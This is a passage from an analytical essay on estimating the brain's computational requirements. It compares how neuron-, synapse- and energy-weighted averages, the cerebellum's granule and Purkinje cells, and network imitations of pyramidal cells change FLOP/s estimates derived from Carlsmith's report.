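Carlsmith cites a precedent, a 2012 estimate by Martins and colleagues of the information processed by different types of neuron in different regions. It gives 4.3e15 spikes per second through synapses and 5.5e16 bits per second for the whole brain. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 13 bits per spike, which is an event-weighted average. But this average is calculated from the total, so it can't be used to find the total. Converting the estimate from bits per second to FLOP/s would also take a further assumption.

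Nobody has measured how much computation most cell types require, so a sum over cell types and an average multiplier both include the same guesses. Someone who applies a pyramidal cell's multiplier to the whole brain has guessed the granule cell's requirement without writing it down. A sum lets the estimator put a range on each guess, so it is the better method where the evidence is an absolute amount of computation. Where the evidence is a multiplier, converting it to an absolute amount first avoids the question of weights.

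### How far apart the averages can be

Often only the averages are available, and then it helps to know how much harm the wrong one can do. Let s be the number of synapses a neuron receives, m its multiplier, and E[ ] an average over all neurons, each counted once. The neuron-weighted average is E[m]. The synapse-weighted average is E[s × m] / E[s]. By the definition of covariance, E[s × m] = E[s] × E[m] + Cov(s, m), so

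Synapse-weighted / neuron-weighted = 1 + Cov(s, m) / (E[s] × E[m])

The covariance is positive when neurons with many synapses tend to have high multipliers and negative when they tend to have low ones. If synapse count and multiplier are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the two averages agree, however much neurons differ in size or complexity.

The fraction also equals the correlation between s and m multiplied by the relative spread (standard deviation divided by mean) of s and that of m. For synapses, the fraction is about 3.9 on the counts above if all cells of a type are treated as identical. Without Purkinje cells, which make up 0.03% of the brain's neurons, it would be about 2.0.

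Energy use per neuron can replace s in the formula. Herculano-Houzel found that average energy use per neuron is nearly constant across species, but this doesn't make neuron and energy weights the same, because the formula depends on variation between cells within a brain.

The formula has a counterpart in sampling. The multiplier can be estimated by testing a few neurons and dividing their total actual compute by their total baseline compute, but the estimate is biased if all the neurons are drawn with equal probability. *Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) gives the remedy for ratios of this kind, which here means drawing the first neuron with probability proportional to its baseline compute and the others with equal probability from those left.

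The multiplier from a single template cell is an unbiased estimate of the correct average if researchers drew the cell with probability proportional to its baseline compute. If the baseline assigns one FLOP to each event and arrival rates are equal, 90% of such draws would pick a cortical neuron, 6.5% a Purkinje cell and under 0.2% a granule cell. If it assigns the same compute to every neuron, 80% would pick a granule cell and 19% a cortical neuron. Neuroscientists didn't choose the pyramidal cell at random, but these percentages indicate which baseline it can represent.

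### If the cortex is complex

Suppose every cortical neuron has the same multiplier and all other neurons have a multiplier of 1. The cortex has 19% of the brain's neurons, 90% of its synapses by the counts above, and 78% of its energy use, counting the cortex's white matter.

| Multiplier in the cortex | Neuron-weighted | Synapse-weighted | Energy-weighted | Synapse-weighted ÷ neuron-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
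| 2 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 9.1 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 90 | 78 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 190 | 898 | 780 | 4.7 |

With the smallest estimates of the cerebellum's synapse count, the cortex has 94% of the total, and a multiplier of 10 for cortical neurons gives a synapse-weighted average of 9.5. Leaving white matter out of the energy figures lowers the cortex's energy share to 72% and the energy-weighted average to 7.5.

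The last column levels off. If one group of neurons has a fraction x of the neurons, a fraction y of the synapses and a multiplier m, while all other neurons have a multiplier of 1, the ratio of the averages is

(1 + y(m − 1)) / (1 + x(m − 1))

As m grows, this approaches y/x, which equals the synapses per neuron in the group divided by the synapses per neuron in the whole brain. For the cortex that is 9,200 / 1,940, or 4.7. Even if the cortex had every synapse in the brain, the ratio could not exceed 1/0.19, or 5.3.

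The ceiling depends on the neuron count. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies whose averages run from 10.2 to 21 billion cortical neurons. With 69 billion cerebellar neurons, those two extremes put the cortex's share of neurons at 13% and 23%, and the ceiling at about 7 and 4, respectively. In this example, the synapse-weighted and energy-weighted averages differ by a factor of less than 1.3 whatever the multiplier, since both weightings give the cortex most of the weight.

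### If only Purkinje cells are complex

The picture changes if the complexity is in Purkinje cells alone. They have 0.035% of the neurons and 6.5% of the synapses.

| Multiplier in Purkinje cells | Neuron-weighted | Synapse-weighted | Synapse-weighted ÷ neuron-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.003 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 66 | 49 |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 647 | 144 |

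The ceiling is 360,000 / 1,940, or about 185. It ranges from about 155 to 250 for 300,000 to 500,000 inputs per cell. The number of Purkinje cells barely affects it, since doubling the cells doubles both their share of neurons and their share of synapses. With 15 million cells instead of 30 million, the ceiling would be 191.

If the baseline is one FLOP per event, arrival rates matter more than any of these counts. The ceiling falls to about 20 if spikes reach Purkinje cells a tenth as often per synapse as they reach other cells, and rises to nearly 1,200 if they arrive ten times as often.

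The ratio approaches a ceiling in the hundreds only when the multiplier is very large. It gets halfway to its ceiling when the multiplier is about 1 divided by the group's share of neurons, which is 2,900 for Purkinje cells and about 6 for the cortex.

There are reasons to expect some extra complexity. *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity* reports simulations in which the dendrites of a human cell could process 51 input patterns, compared with 8 for a mouse cell. The number of patterns doesn't directly give a number of FLOPs, but suppose that each pattern needs its own dendritic sub-unit, which is recalculated every millisecond and takes as many FLOPs as in Carlsmith's toy model. The sub-units and the soma would then need 571,000 FLOP/s on top of the 360,000 for synaptic events, making the multiplier 2.6. The synapse-weighted average would be 1.10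 and the neuron-weighted average 1.0006.

At the other extreme, the tree argument limits a neuron to at most one non-linear step per input. With the same assumed compute per operation, this caps the multiplier at about 11,000. The cap is the same for a pyramidal cell and a granule cell, because both the neuron's compute and the baseline scale with the number of inputs, which cancels. A Purkinje cell's size therefore does not by itself give it a high multiplier on an event baseline. It would need more sub-units per synapse than other neurons have. If every neuron were at the cap, all the averages would be equal.

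Energy weighting is harder to apply here because brain scans measure energy use by region, not by cell type. The cerebellum uses about 12.5% of the brain's energy, but its average multiplier still depends on how its cells are weighted. If Purkinje cells have a multiplier of 1,000, the cerebellum's average is 1.4 when weighted by neurons and 975 when weighted by synapses, which makes the brain's energy-weighted average 1.05 or 123, respectively. Weighting each cell type by its energy use would avoid this problem, but it requires a figure for Purkinje cells. If they used a fifth of the cerebellum's energy, for illustration, the brain's average would be 26.

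### If only granule cells are complex

If granule cells are the complex ones, the neuron-weighted average is instead the larger one, by a factor of up to 1,940 / 4, or about 485. Granule cells make up 80% of the neurons but have under 0.2% of the synapses, so the covariance is negative.

Such a multiplier doesn't require exotic biology. Running Izhikevich's model for each granule cell gives the cell a multiplier of 3,250 on a baseline of one FLOP per event. If all other neurons have a multiplier of 1, the correct total is 1.1e15 FLOP/s. Weighting by neuron count instead gives an average multiplier of about 2,600 and a total of 4.4e17 FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17. If the complex neurons are in the cortex, the wrong weights put the total off by a factor of about 5 at most, which is small compared with that range. How much the choice of average matters therefore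 depends on which cells are complex and on the baseline used to measure their complexity.

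## Weighting by neuron count

The case for counting neurons equally is that every neuron has to turn its inputs into spikes or silence, whether it has four synapses or 360,000. A program that simulates the brain usually recalculates each neuron's state at every time step, which takes about as many FLOPs for a tiny cell as for a huge one. If these updates make up most of the computation, a cell's number of synapses barely matters, and the correct average gives every neuron the same weight.

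Izhikevich's model shows why the cost of an update doesn't depend on the number of synapses. It describes a neuron with two equations:

v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, u is a slower variable that pulls the voltage back down after a spike, and a and b are constants that set the type of cell. I is the total input current from all the synapses. Adding up the inputs takes additional computation, which grows with the number of spikes that arrive. After that, moving any neuron forward by a millisecond takes the same 13 FLOPs.

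The 2009 cortical simulator by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, which Carlsmith cites, updated every neuron at every step but updated a synapse only when a spike arrived there.

### When updates outweigh synaptic events

Low firing rates strengthen the case for counting neurons. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) puts the average rate in the cortex at about 0.16 spikes per second, using Lennie's calculation from the cortex's glucose use and the energy each spike uses. If spikes reach a cortical neuron's 9,200 synapses at that rate, the neuron receives about 1,500 synaptic events per second. At one FLOP per event, Izhikevich's 13,000 FLOP/s for updates is about nine times the compute needed for synaptic events. At one spike per synapse per second, it is only 1.4 times as much.

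Some experts expect updates to take very little compute. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter* (2019), the computer scientist Pearlmutter expects firing decisions to be "in the noise" next to spikes through synapses, because the brain has so many fewer neurons than synapses. But this reasoning considers only the numbers of neurons and synapses, not how often a computer has to do work for each.

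Whether he is right depends on how many FLOPs an event takes. Pearlmutter thought 100 was reasonable, before doubling it for learning. At 100 FLOPs per event and 1e14 events a second, the middle of Carlsmith's range, the events take 1e16 FLOP/s, about nine times as much as running Izhikevich's model for every neuron. At one FLOP per event they take only 1e14 FLOP/s, and the neuron updates take eleven times as much. The argument for weighting by neuron count therefore holds only if events take few FLOPs, firing rates are low or the neuron model takes many FLOPs.

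### Firing decisions across the whole brain

Carlsmith scales several neuron models to 1e11 neurons. The table below gives three of them. Its last two columns apply the same compute per neuron to the 69 billion neurons of the cerebellum and the 16 billion of the cortex.

| Model | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | Total for 1e11 neurons (FLOP/s) | Cerebellum (FLOP/s) | Cortex (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
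| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 100 | 1e13 | 7e12 | 1.6e12 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1,000 | about 1e15 | 9e14 | 2.1e14 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 10,000 | about 1e17 | 8e16 | 2.0e16 |

The threshold unit is the ReLU used in artificial neural networks, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Carlsmith calls its 10-millisecond time step a ballpark figure. He also lists a deep network that imitates a single cortical cell, and using it would bring the total to about 1e21.

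The total varies by a factor of 10,000 between rows, but the cerebellum always accounts for about 80% of it, nearly all from granule cells. With Izhikevich's model, the granule cells need more than four times as much computation as the whole cerebral cortex. The 30 million Purkinje cells, which provide all the output of the cerebellar cortex, need 4e11 FLOP/s under the same model, or less than 0.04% of the total.

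Carlsmith treats Izhikevich's model as a decent default and thinks that Hodgkin-Huxley is probably more than the brain's tasks require. One reason is that simpler models have had some success at predicting spikes. Another is that, according to Dong Song, a neuroscientist he interviewed, the effects of the different ion channels in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are highly redundant, so fewer equations could reproduce the same behaviour. These arguments affect the size of the total but not the 80%, which follows from giving every neuron the same model, the same time step and its own calculation.

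### Whether each neuron needs its own calculation

Many neurons may do the same job. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that the brain spreads each variable over a great many neurons, probably because one neuron alone would be too unreliable. A digital computer is reliable enough that it could store the variable once. Carlsmith also cites a 2017 result by Wärnberg and Kumar that the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons stays within a space of about ten dimensions. Carlsmith would investigate this next if he had more time, since it could greatly reduce the estimate of the computing power needed.

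If neurons were equally redundant everywhere, accounting for this would lower the total but leave the cerebellum's share at 80%. Granule cells could be more redundant than most neurons, since many of them receive input from the same mossy fibres. But a long-standing theory from David Marr implies that few of them are redundant. It holds that the cerebellum has a large number of granule cells so that different combinations of inputs activate different cells, which makes similar patterns easier for Purkinje cells to tell apart.

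### How often a granule cell needs updating

Event-driven methods would remove most of a granule cell's updates. If each of its four inputs is active once a second, only about 0.4% of one-millisecond steps contain an input. In the simplest spiking models the voltage decays exponentially between inputs, so a computer can calculate the voltage after a gap of any length in a single step.

Skipping empty steps removes nearly all the computation for granule cells but little or none for cortical neurons. A cortical neuron with 9,200 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets about nine inputs per millisecond, so almost no step is empty. Even at 0.16 spikes per second, 77% of steps contain at least one input. If each update still takes 13 FLOPs, skipping empty steps cuts the cerebellum's share of the firing-decision budget from 80% to about 2%.

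This result depends on how often the mossy fibres fire, which can be far more than once a second. If each fires 50 times a second, at random moments, a granule cell receives 200 inputs a second, 18% of its steps contain an input, and the cerebellum's share is 42%.

Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, suggested to Carlsmith that a computer could work in batches, collecting a neuron's inputs over several time steps and then calculating which spikes the neuron would have fired in that time. If a 10-millisecond batch took the same 13 FLOPs as a single step, the total would fall to a tenth. But every neuron would need the same number of batches, so the cerebellum would still account for 80% of the total.

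The batches probably wouldn't all take the same amount of computation, though. At one spike per second per synapse, a cortical neuron receives about 92 spikes in 10 milliseconds, and their order might affect when it fires, so the calculation could take more than 13 FLOPs. At the same rate, a granule cell with four inputs receives no spikes in 96% of its batches. Batching could therefore reduce computation much more for granule cells than for cortical neurons.

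Long batches also blur the timing of spikes. Carlsmith guesses that a neuron's firing rate is enough information in many contexts, but not all. Neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to differences of less than ten microseconds. Hansel and colleagues reported in 1998 that, with standard numerical methods, a simulation of simple spiking neurons can need steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce how a large network synchronises. Chris Eliasmith typically uses one-millisecond steps in his simulations, which perform tasks such as recognising numbers. A shorter step for every neuron would raise all the totals in the table without changing the split. A shorter step for only a few types of neuron would add another difference between types that counting neurons equally leaves out.

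### Paying only for spikes

Sarpeshkar's method counts 1,200 FLOPs for a neuron only when it fires. At his average rate of five spikes per second, 86 billion neurons need 5e14 FLOP/s, 200 times less than running the Hodgkin-Huxley model continuously.

The cerebellum's share is still 80% if all neurons fire equally often. If granule cells fire 0.1 times a second and all other neurons once a second, it is 29%. If granule cells fire three times a second, as in the rat model of Howarth and colleagues, and all other neurons fire 0.16 times a second, the AI Impacts rate, it is 99%. The 99% figure mixes species, but it shows that counting spikes can give the cerebellum an even larger share than counting neurons.

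One problem with this method is that a silent neuron may do as much computation as one that fires. It still combines its inputs, and a computer simulating it must track their total to determine whether it stayed below the threshold. Sarpeshkar's estimate covers some of this computation separately, by allowing about 40 FLOPs per synaptic event for the rise and fall of each input. Computation done for each event should be weighted by the number of events, so his method is only partly a neuron count.

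### One model for every neuron

The 80% share also depends on the assumption that granule cells need as detailed a model as cortical cells. Carlsmith's list of attempts to predict neurons' behaviour suggests that some cells are easier to model than others. Gerstner and Naud reported in 2009 that a simple spiking model with a moving threshold predicted 59.6% of a pyramidal cell's spikes and 81.6% of the spikes of an interneuron, a cell that mostly inhibits its neighbours. In their 2012 review, several simple models predicted 60–82% of the predictable spikes for pyramidal cells and 60–100% for fast-spiking interneurons.

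Researchers in these experiments injected current directly into the soma of cells in a dish, which bypasses the dendrites. Pyramidal cells have much larger dendritic trees than most interneurons, so the tests probably understate the difference between the two cell types.

Carlsmith's list doesn't mention granule cells, so an estimate that weights by neurons gets 80% of its total from a cell type that these tests don't cover. It is also unclear what a good model of a granule cell would have to reproduce, because researchers don't know what the cells compute. A circuit of about 30 neurons in the crustacean stomach shows that whether a model is good enough depends on what the circuit is for. The circuit produces rhythms that control the animal's muscles, and single-compartment models of the Hodgkin-Huxley type reproduce those rhythms well. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith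 that its biophysical details also help it to move smoothly between different modes, which most models can't do.

Dendrites further weaken the case for equal weights, because an update takes the same amount of computation for every cell only if the cells are modeled as point neurons. Carlsmith's toy model has one dendritic sub-unit for every 100 synapses. If the sub-units are recalculated every millisecond, simulating a cortical neuron with 92 of them takes about 1 million FLOP/s, not counting the delivery of its inputs, and simulating a Purkinje cell with 3,600 takes 40 million. A granule cell has too few inputs to fill one sub-unit, so the Izhikevich model can still be used for it.

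| Assumption | Total (FLOP/s) | Cerebellum's share |
|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich's model for every neuron, every millisecond | 1.1e15 | 80% |
| The same, but a 5-FLOP model for granule cells | 5.7e14 | 61% |
| Izhikevich's model, with granule cells updated only when an input arrives (50 spikes per second per input) | 3.8e14 | 42% |
| The same, with one spike per second per input | 2.2e14 | 2% |
| Dendritic sub-units for all cells except granule cells | 1.9e16 | 11% |
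| Hodgkin-Huxley outside the cerebellum, Izhikevich inside it | 2.1e16 | 4% |

The second row uses Izhikevich's figure of 5 FLOPs per millisecond for the simplest spiking models. Each change from the first row lowers granule cells' share because it reduces the computation assigned to them relative to other neurons. Their share would rise if they needed a more detailed model than cortical neurons, but no current evidence suggests that they do.

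Weighting by neuron count is still correct for a simulation that updates every neuron at every step with the same model, because it spends as much computation on a granule cell as on any other neuron. But someone estimating how much computation the brain's abilities require has no reason to choose such a wasteful program.

### Leaving the cerebellum out

A common fix is to leave out the cerebellum and count only the 16 to 20 billion neurons of the cortex, still weighting them equally. With Izhikevich's model, this lowers the total from 1.1e15 FLOP/s to between 2.1e14 and 2.6e14 FLOP/s.

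Carlsmith, following a suggestion from Amodei, considers whether an estimate could leave out the cerebellum. The main argument for doing so is that a very small number of people have no cerebellum, and some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected, if at all. If someone can hold a conversation without a cerebellum, the rest of the brain must be able to supply all the computation that conversation requires. This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to the tasks the person can do, at the level they can do them.

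How well such people function therefore matters. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, accept that people without cerebellar hemispheres exist but call the claim that they function normally a "neuromyth". They write that every well-studied case showed evidence of problems with movement, such as late walking and slurred speech, and with cognition, such as late language, low intelligence and poor results at school. Children with other malformations of the cerebellum have similar difficulties, and more severe malformations generally go with worse outcomes. That pattern is stronger evidence than any single case, although a condition that damages the cerebellum may also damage other parts of the brain.

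There are too few cases to settle how large the effect is. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, a case study of one patient over time, notes that many people with the condition die early and that the data on the behaviour of living patients are few and inconsistent. Most patients also have small remnants of cerebellar tissue. The known cases may underrepresent both the most and least affected people, since the former may die before anyone can test them and the latter may never have a brain scan.

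People can also function surprisingly well after losing other parts of the brain. Carlsmith cites a study of hemispherectomy, an operation that removes or disconnects one half of the cerebrum, in patients with severe epilepsy. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 patients. Fiez and Stoodley add that language can survive remarkably well when surgeons remove the left hemisphere early in life, yet neuroscientists still regard that hemisphere as the main site of language. If the reports about missing cerebellums justify leaving 69 billion neurons out of an estimate, the hemispherectomy results would justify leaving out half the cortex.

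### What the cerebellum contributes to thinking

Diedrichsen and McDougle (2026), in *How does the cerebellum contribute to cognitive functions?*, consider the cerebellum's importance for cognition firmly established by anatomy, brain imaging and studies of patients, though researchers once regarded it as purely a motor structure. They say that nobody knows exactly what it contributes to cognition.

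Studies of patients are the most relevant evidence on whether an estimate can leave out the cerebellum, because they show what people lose without it. *The cognitive cerebellum*, a review, describes patients with damage confined to the cerebellum who had changes in thinking and emotion that damage to the cortex could not fully explain. Schmahmann and Sherman named this pattern cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome. But the evidence in adults is mixed, and many patients score within the normal range on standard tests.

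Fiez and Stoodley offer several explanations for the normal scores. Studies often pool patients whose damage is in different places, and patients can compensate with other parts of the brain. The tests mostly come from theories about the cerebrum, and they may miss a loss of speed or fluency. Damage to the cerebellum makes people's movements badly timed and poorly coordinated without paralysing them, and Fiez and Stoodley think it affects language in a similar way. These explanations are plausible, but they make the hypothesis harder to disprove, since a patient with normal scores could always have a deficit that the tests missed.

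Brain scans of healthy people can show which parts of the cerebellum are active during a task, but not whether the task depends on them. *A bias-accounting meta-analytic approach refines and expands the cerebellar behavioral topography* pooled many imaging studies and found that activity during language, working memory and social tasks clusters in consistent places. A small area called right Crus I was active during many kinds of cognitive task. The wiring between the cerebellum and the cortex fits these results. *Probing the linguistic cerebellum* describes a study that traced pathways between language areas in the two regions and found that the pathways from the cerebellum to the cortex had a greater volume than those running the other way.

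Fiez and Stoodley also suggest that the cerebellum may be especially important for learning, by predicting the results of actions and correcting wrong predictions. If so, people without it might manage familiar tasks but learn new ones more slowly. An estimate for familiar tasks could then leave it out, but Carlsmith's estimate covers everything the brain can do, including learning new tasks. He also thinks that skills such as neurosurgery and calligraphy probably depend on the cerebellum, and that it would be surprising if evolution had kept such a large, energy-intensive structure if it weren't needed.

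None of this evidence shows how much computation the cerebellum does, since a region can be essential and still take little computation to simulate. Fiez and Stoodley argue from neuron count to importance. They ask how a structure with more than half of the brain's neurons could receive so little attention, given that many people regard the neuron as the brain's basic unit of computing. But if most of those neurons are granule cells that each compute little, the count is a poor guide to how much the cerebellum computes.

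### What leaving it out does to the total

The effect of leaving out the cerebellum depends on how the estimate weights the brain's parts.

| Weighting | Cerebellum's share of the baseline total | Total with the cerebellum ÷ total without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron count | 80% | 5 |
| Synapses received | 2–9% | 1.02–1.10 |
| Energy use | 6–13% | 1.06–1.15 |

One of Carlsmith's reasons for not pursuing the question further is that even the factor of 5 is less than an order of magnitude. Another is that his estimates depend mostly on synaptic events, and the cerebellum probably has a much smaller share of those than of neurons.

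Leaving out the cerebellum also brings the three averages closer together. In the earlier example, with a multiplier of 100 in the cortex and 1 everywhere else, the whole-brain averages are 20 by neurons, 90 by synapses and 78 by energy. Without the cerebellum they are 96, 96 and 89, because the cortex then has nearly all of the neurons as well as most of the synapses and energy use. Counting only cortical neurons therefore gives nearly the same multiplier as weighting the whole brain by synapses. The averages move closer because the granule cells are removed, and this would happen even if every task required the cerebellum.

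However, leaving out the cerebellum also removes the Purkinje cells. In the earlier example, where only Purkinje cells are complex and have a multiplier of 1,000, the synapse-weighted average multiplier is 66 for the whole brain but 1 without the cerebellum.

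## Published estimates that multiplied one cell's cost by every neuron

Some estimates calculate FLOP/s per neuron from one cell or a small piece of tissue, then multiply by the number of neurons in the brain. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained an artificial neural network to imitate one cortical cell, and Carlsmith calculated the FLOP/s needed to run such a network for every neuron. Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, derived FLOP/s per neuron from anatomy in a 2015 blog post. The inventor Ray Kurzweil started from a simulation of a piece of cerebellum in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

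| Estimate | Template | FLOP/s per neuron | Neurons | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, from the imitation network | Pyramidal cell of a rat | 2e10 | 1e11 | 2e21 |
| Dettmers | Neuron with 10,000 synapses | 1.25e10 | 8.6e10 | 1.075e21 |
| Kurzweil | Patch of cerebellum | 1e4 | 1e11 | 1e15 |

The highest total is two million times the lowest.

### A network that imitates one pyramidal cell

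Beniaguev and colleagues trained networks to imitate a computer model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The model includes the cell's full dendritic tree and two kinds of excitatory receptor. AMPA receptors let current in whenever transmitter reaches them. NMDA receptors pass little current unless the nearby voltage is already high, so the effect of one input depends on whether its neighbours are active too. The group fed the model random spikes for more than 200 hours of simulated time, then trained the networks to predict, for each millisecond, whether the cell would fire and what its voltage would be.

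The first network to meet their standard had seven layers of 128 units and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. Its spike predictions had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.9911, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating the moments when the cell fired from those when it didn't. The network also accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. The group's revised version, published in 2021, gives the number of layers needed as five to eight. Beniaguev's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, reprints the revised version.

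Carlsmith counted the operations layer by layer. Every millisecond, the 128 units in the first layer each combine 35 time steps of all 1,278 inputs, which takes 5.7 million multiplications in total and as many additions. In each of the other six layers, 128 units combine 35 time steps of the previous layer's 128 outputs, which adds 3.4 million of each operation across the six layers. The total is 9.2 million of each. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* gives the same number for the network's trainable parameters, taken from its source code. At two FLOPs per parameter per millisecond, one cell needs 1.8e10 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds to 2e10. The rounded figure is about 1.5 million times the FLOP/s needed for Izhikevich's model.

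### From 100 billion neurons to 16 billion, and back

Carlsmith's total of 2e21 is based on applying the pyramidal cell's network to every neuron, including the granule cells in the cerebellum. Applying it only to the 16 billion cortical neurons reduces the total by a factor of six, to 3.2e20, which is still 3,000 times the top of Carlsmith's preferred range. Running Izhikevich's model for all the other neurons adds a negligible amount, less than 1e15.

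Scaling by synapse count raises the total again. The network has 1,278 inputs and needs about 1.6e7 FLOP/s per input. At that rate, the cortex's 1.5e14 synapses would require 2.3e21 FLOP/s.

The two corrections nearly cancel, since dropping the neurons outside the cortex divides the total by about six and counting real synapses multiplies it by about seven. The average cortical neuron has about 9,200 synapses, 7.2 times the network's 1,278 inputs, so scaling by synapses raises the estimate for each cortical neuron from 2e10 to 1.4e11. The original total was already near the corrected one because 1e11 neurons with 1,278 inputs each would have 1.28e14 synapses, which happens to be close to the real number for the cortex.

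Whether the computation per neuron should grow with the number of inputs depends partly on which synapses matter. *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons* reports that human pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 have 15,000 to 30,000 synapses each, far more than 1,278. But Beniaguev cites evidence that about 90% of a cortical neuron's excitatory synapses have a negligible effect on the voltage at the soma, leaving around 1,000 substantial ones out of 10,000. If the weak synapses can be left out, 1,278 inputs is about right and the total stays near 3e20. However, a thousand weak inputs arriving at once can add up, so the weak synapses may not be negligible together.

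Only the network's first layer grows with the number of inputs. Extending the network to 9,200 inputs while keeping 128 units in each layer therefore raises the computation per cell by a factor of about 4.9, less than the factor of 7.2 given by scaling with synapse count.

A more efficient program would avoid most of the first layer's computation by skipping the zeros in the input. Each spike would then take 4,480 additions in that layer (35 time steps for each of 128 units). At one spike per second per input, 1,278 inputs would take 5.7 million FLOP/s, against 6.9 billion for the other six layers. Going from 1,278 inputs to 9,200 would raise the total by only 0.5%, so an estimator should multiply by the number of cortical neurons and can ignore their synapses.

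| How the network's cost is scaled | FLOP/s per cortical neuron | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| By 1e11 neurons | 2e10 | 2e21 |
| By 16 billion cortical neurons | 2e10 | 3.2e20 |
| By 1.5e14 cortical synapses | 1.4e11 | 2.3e21 |
| By cortical neurons, with a first layer of 9,200 inputs | 8.9e10 | 1.4e21 |
| By cortical neurons, with first-layer work only when spikes arrive | 6.9e9 | 1.1e20 |

### What it costs to imitate a cell

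These totals all depend on the assumption that a cell does as much computation as the network that imitates it. A test case in Beniaguev's thesis shows how wrong this can be. Before modeling the pyramidal cell, the group imitated an integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest spiking models, with 100 inputs. A single unit using the previous 80 milliseconds of input did it almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9973. By Carlsmith's counting method, that unit needs 8,000 multiplications and 8,000 additions per millisecond, or 1.6e7 FLOP/s. That is 3,200 times the roughly 5,000 FLOP/s needed to simulate the neuron directly, by Izhikevich's figures.

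This is because the network stores nothing between time steps, so it adds up the last 80 milliseconds of input again every millisecond. A simulated neuron stores its voltage and updates it.

How much compute the NMDA receptors seem to add also depends on how operations are counted. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the receptors from the cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and 43 milliseconds of history was enough to model it. This small network still needs 1.4e10 FLOP/s because most of the computation is in the first layer, so by that count the receptors multiply the compute needed by only 1.3. If the computer skips multiplications by zero, the small network needs about 7 million FLOP/s and the receptors multiply the compute needed by about 900.

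Depth is a poor guide for the same reason. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the seven-layer network's performance had nearly levelled off by four layers, but removing the other three would save only 19% of the FLOPs. The same study trained its own four-layer network, which had 31 million parameters, mainly because it used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond.

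Carlsmith treats the 2e21 figure as interesting but weak evidence, because the network predicts the voltage and the timing of single spikes very precisely, and the brain may not need such precision. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound and expect that smaller networks could do the job. The figure could also be too low if the cell model leaves out biology that matters. As a direct test, they suggest teaching a real pyramidal cell a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single cell could learn this. Even a perfect imitation would not prove that the cell has the network's abilities. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does, even though it may take a supercomputer to predict one.

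*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a much smaller, recurrent model fitted to the same simulated cell with the same 1,278 inputs. The model keeps a set of slowly decaying memory values and updates them at each step, much as a cell keeps its voltage. One version, which first adds up the inputs along each of a set of branches, predicts the cell accurately with 8,104 parameters instead of 9.2 million. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, simulating the cell takes about 1.6e7 FLOP/s, some 1,100 times less than before. The memoryless network needed about the same amount to imitate an integrate-and-fire neuron.

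Scaling the recurrent model to 16 billion cortical neurons gives 2.6e17 FLOP/s, and scaling it to 1.5e14 synapses gives 1.9e18, about seven times as much. Using a better model of the same cell changed the total by a factor of more than a thousand.

*Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) connects these model cells into networks with a fixed total number of parameters, so adding neurons makes each one simpler. The output layer also uses simpler neurons than the main layer, so even the cost of this artificial network would have to be summed by cell type.

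### How much pyramidal cells differ

The template is a single cell, and later work by the same group suggests that it isn't typical even of pyramidal cells. *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which Ido Aizenbud and colleagues compared models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal cells from different cortical layers. They ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each cell and trained a network with three layers of 128 units to predict its spikes. The worse the network did, the more complex they judged the cell to be.

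They turned the score into a Functional Complexity Index, and Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, the page that hosts the trained networks, gives the formula:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The denominator equals 2. A cell that the network predicts with an AUC of 0.999 scores 0, and one that it predicts with an AUC of 0.9 scores 1, so a score higher by 0.5 means ten times the shortfall from perfect prediction. The index ranks cells but can't be used as a complexity multiplier, because all 24 networks have the same number of layers and units. It doesn't measure how much larger a network would have to be to predict the harder cells as well as the easier ones.

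Human cells scored significantly higher than rat cells. Total surface area predicted the score best out of 58 measurements of the dendrites. Giving the models human-like synapses, with more NMDA receptors that respond more sharply to voltage, also raised the score. The most complex rat cells were in layer 5, while the most complex human cells were in layers 2 and 3.

These results suggest opposite corrections to the 2e21 estimate. The template came from the rat's most complex layer, so it probably overstates the complexity of the average rat pyramidal cell. But because it's a rat cell, it may understate the complexity of human ones. AlphaGalileo's press release *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* contrasts human neurons with those of "other mammals", but the study's only other mammal was the rat.

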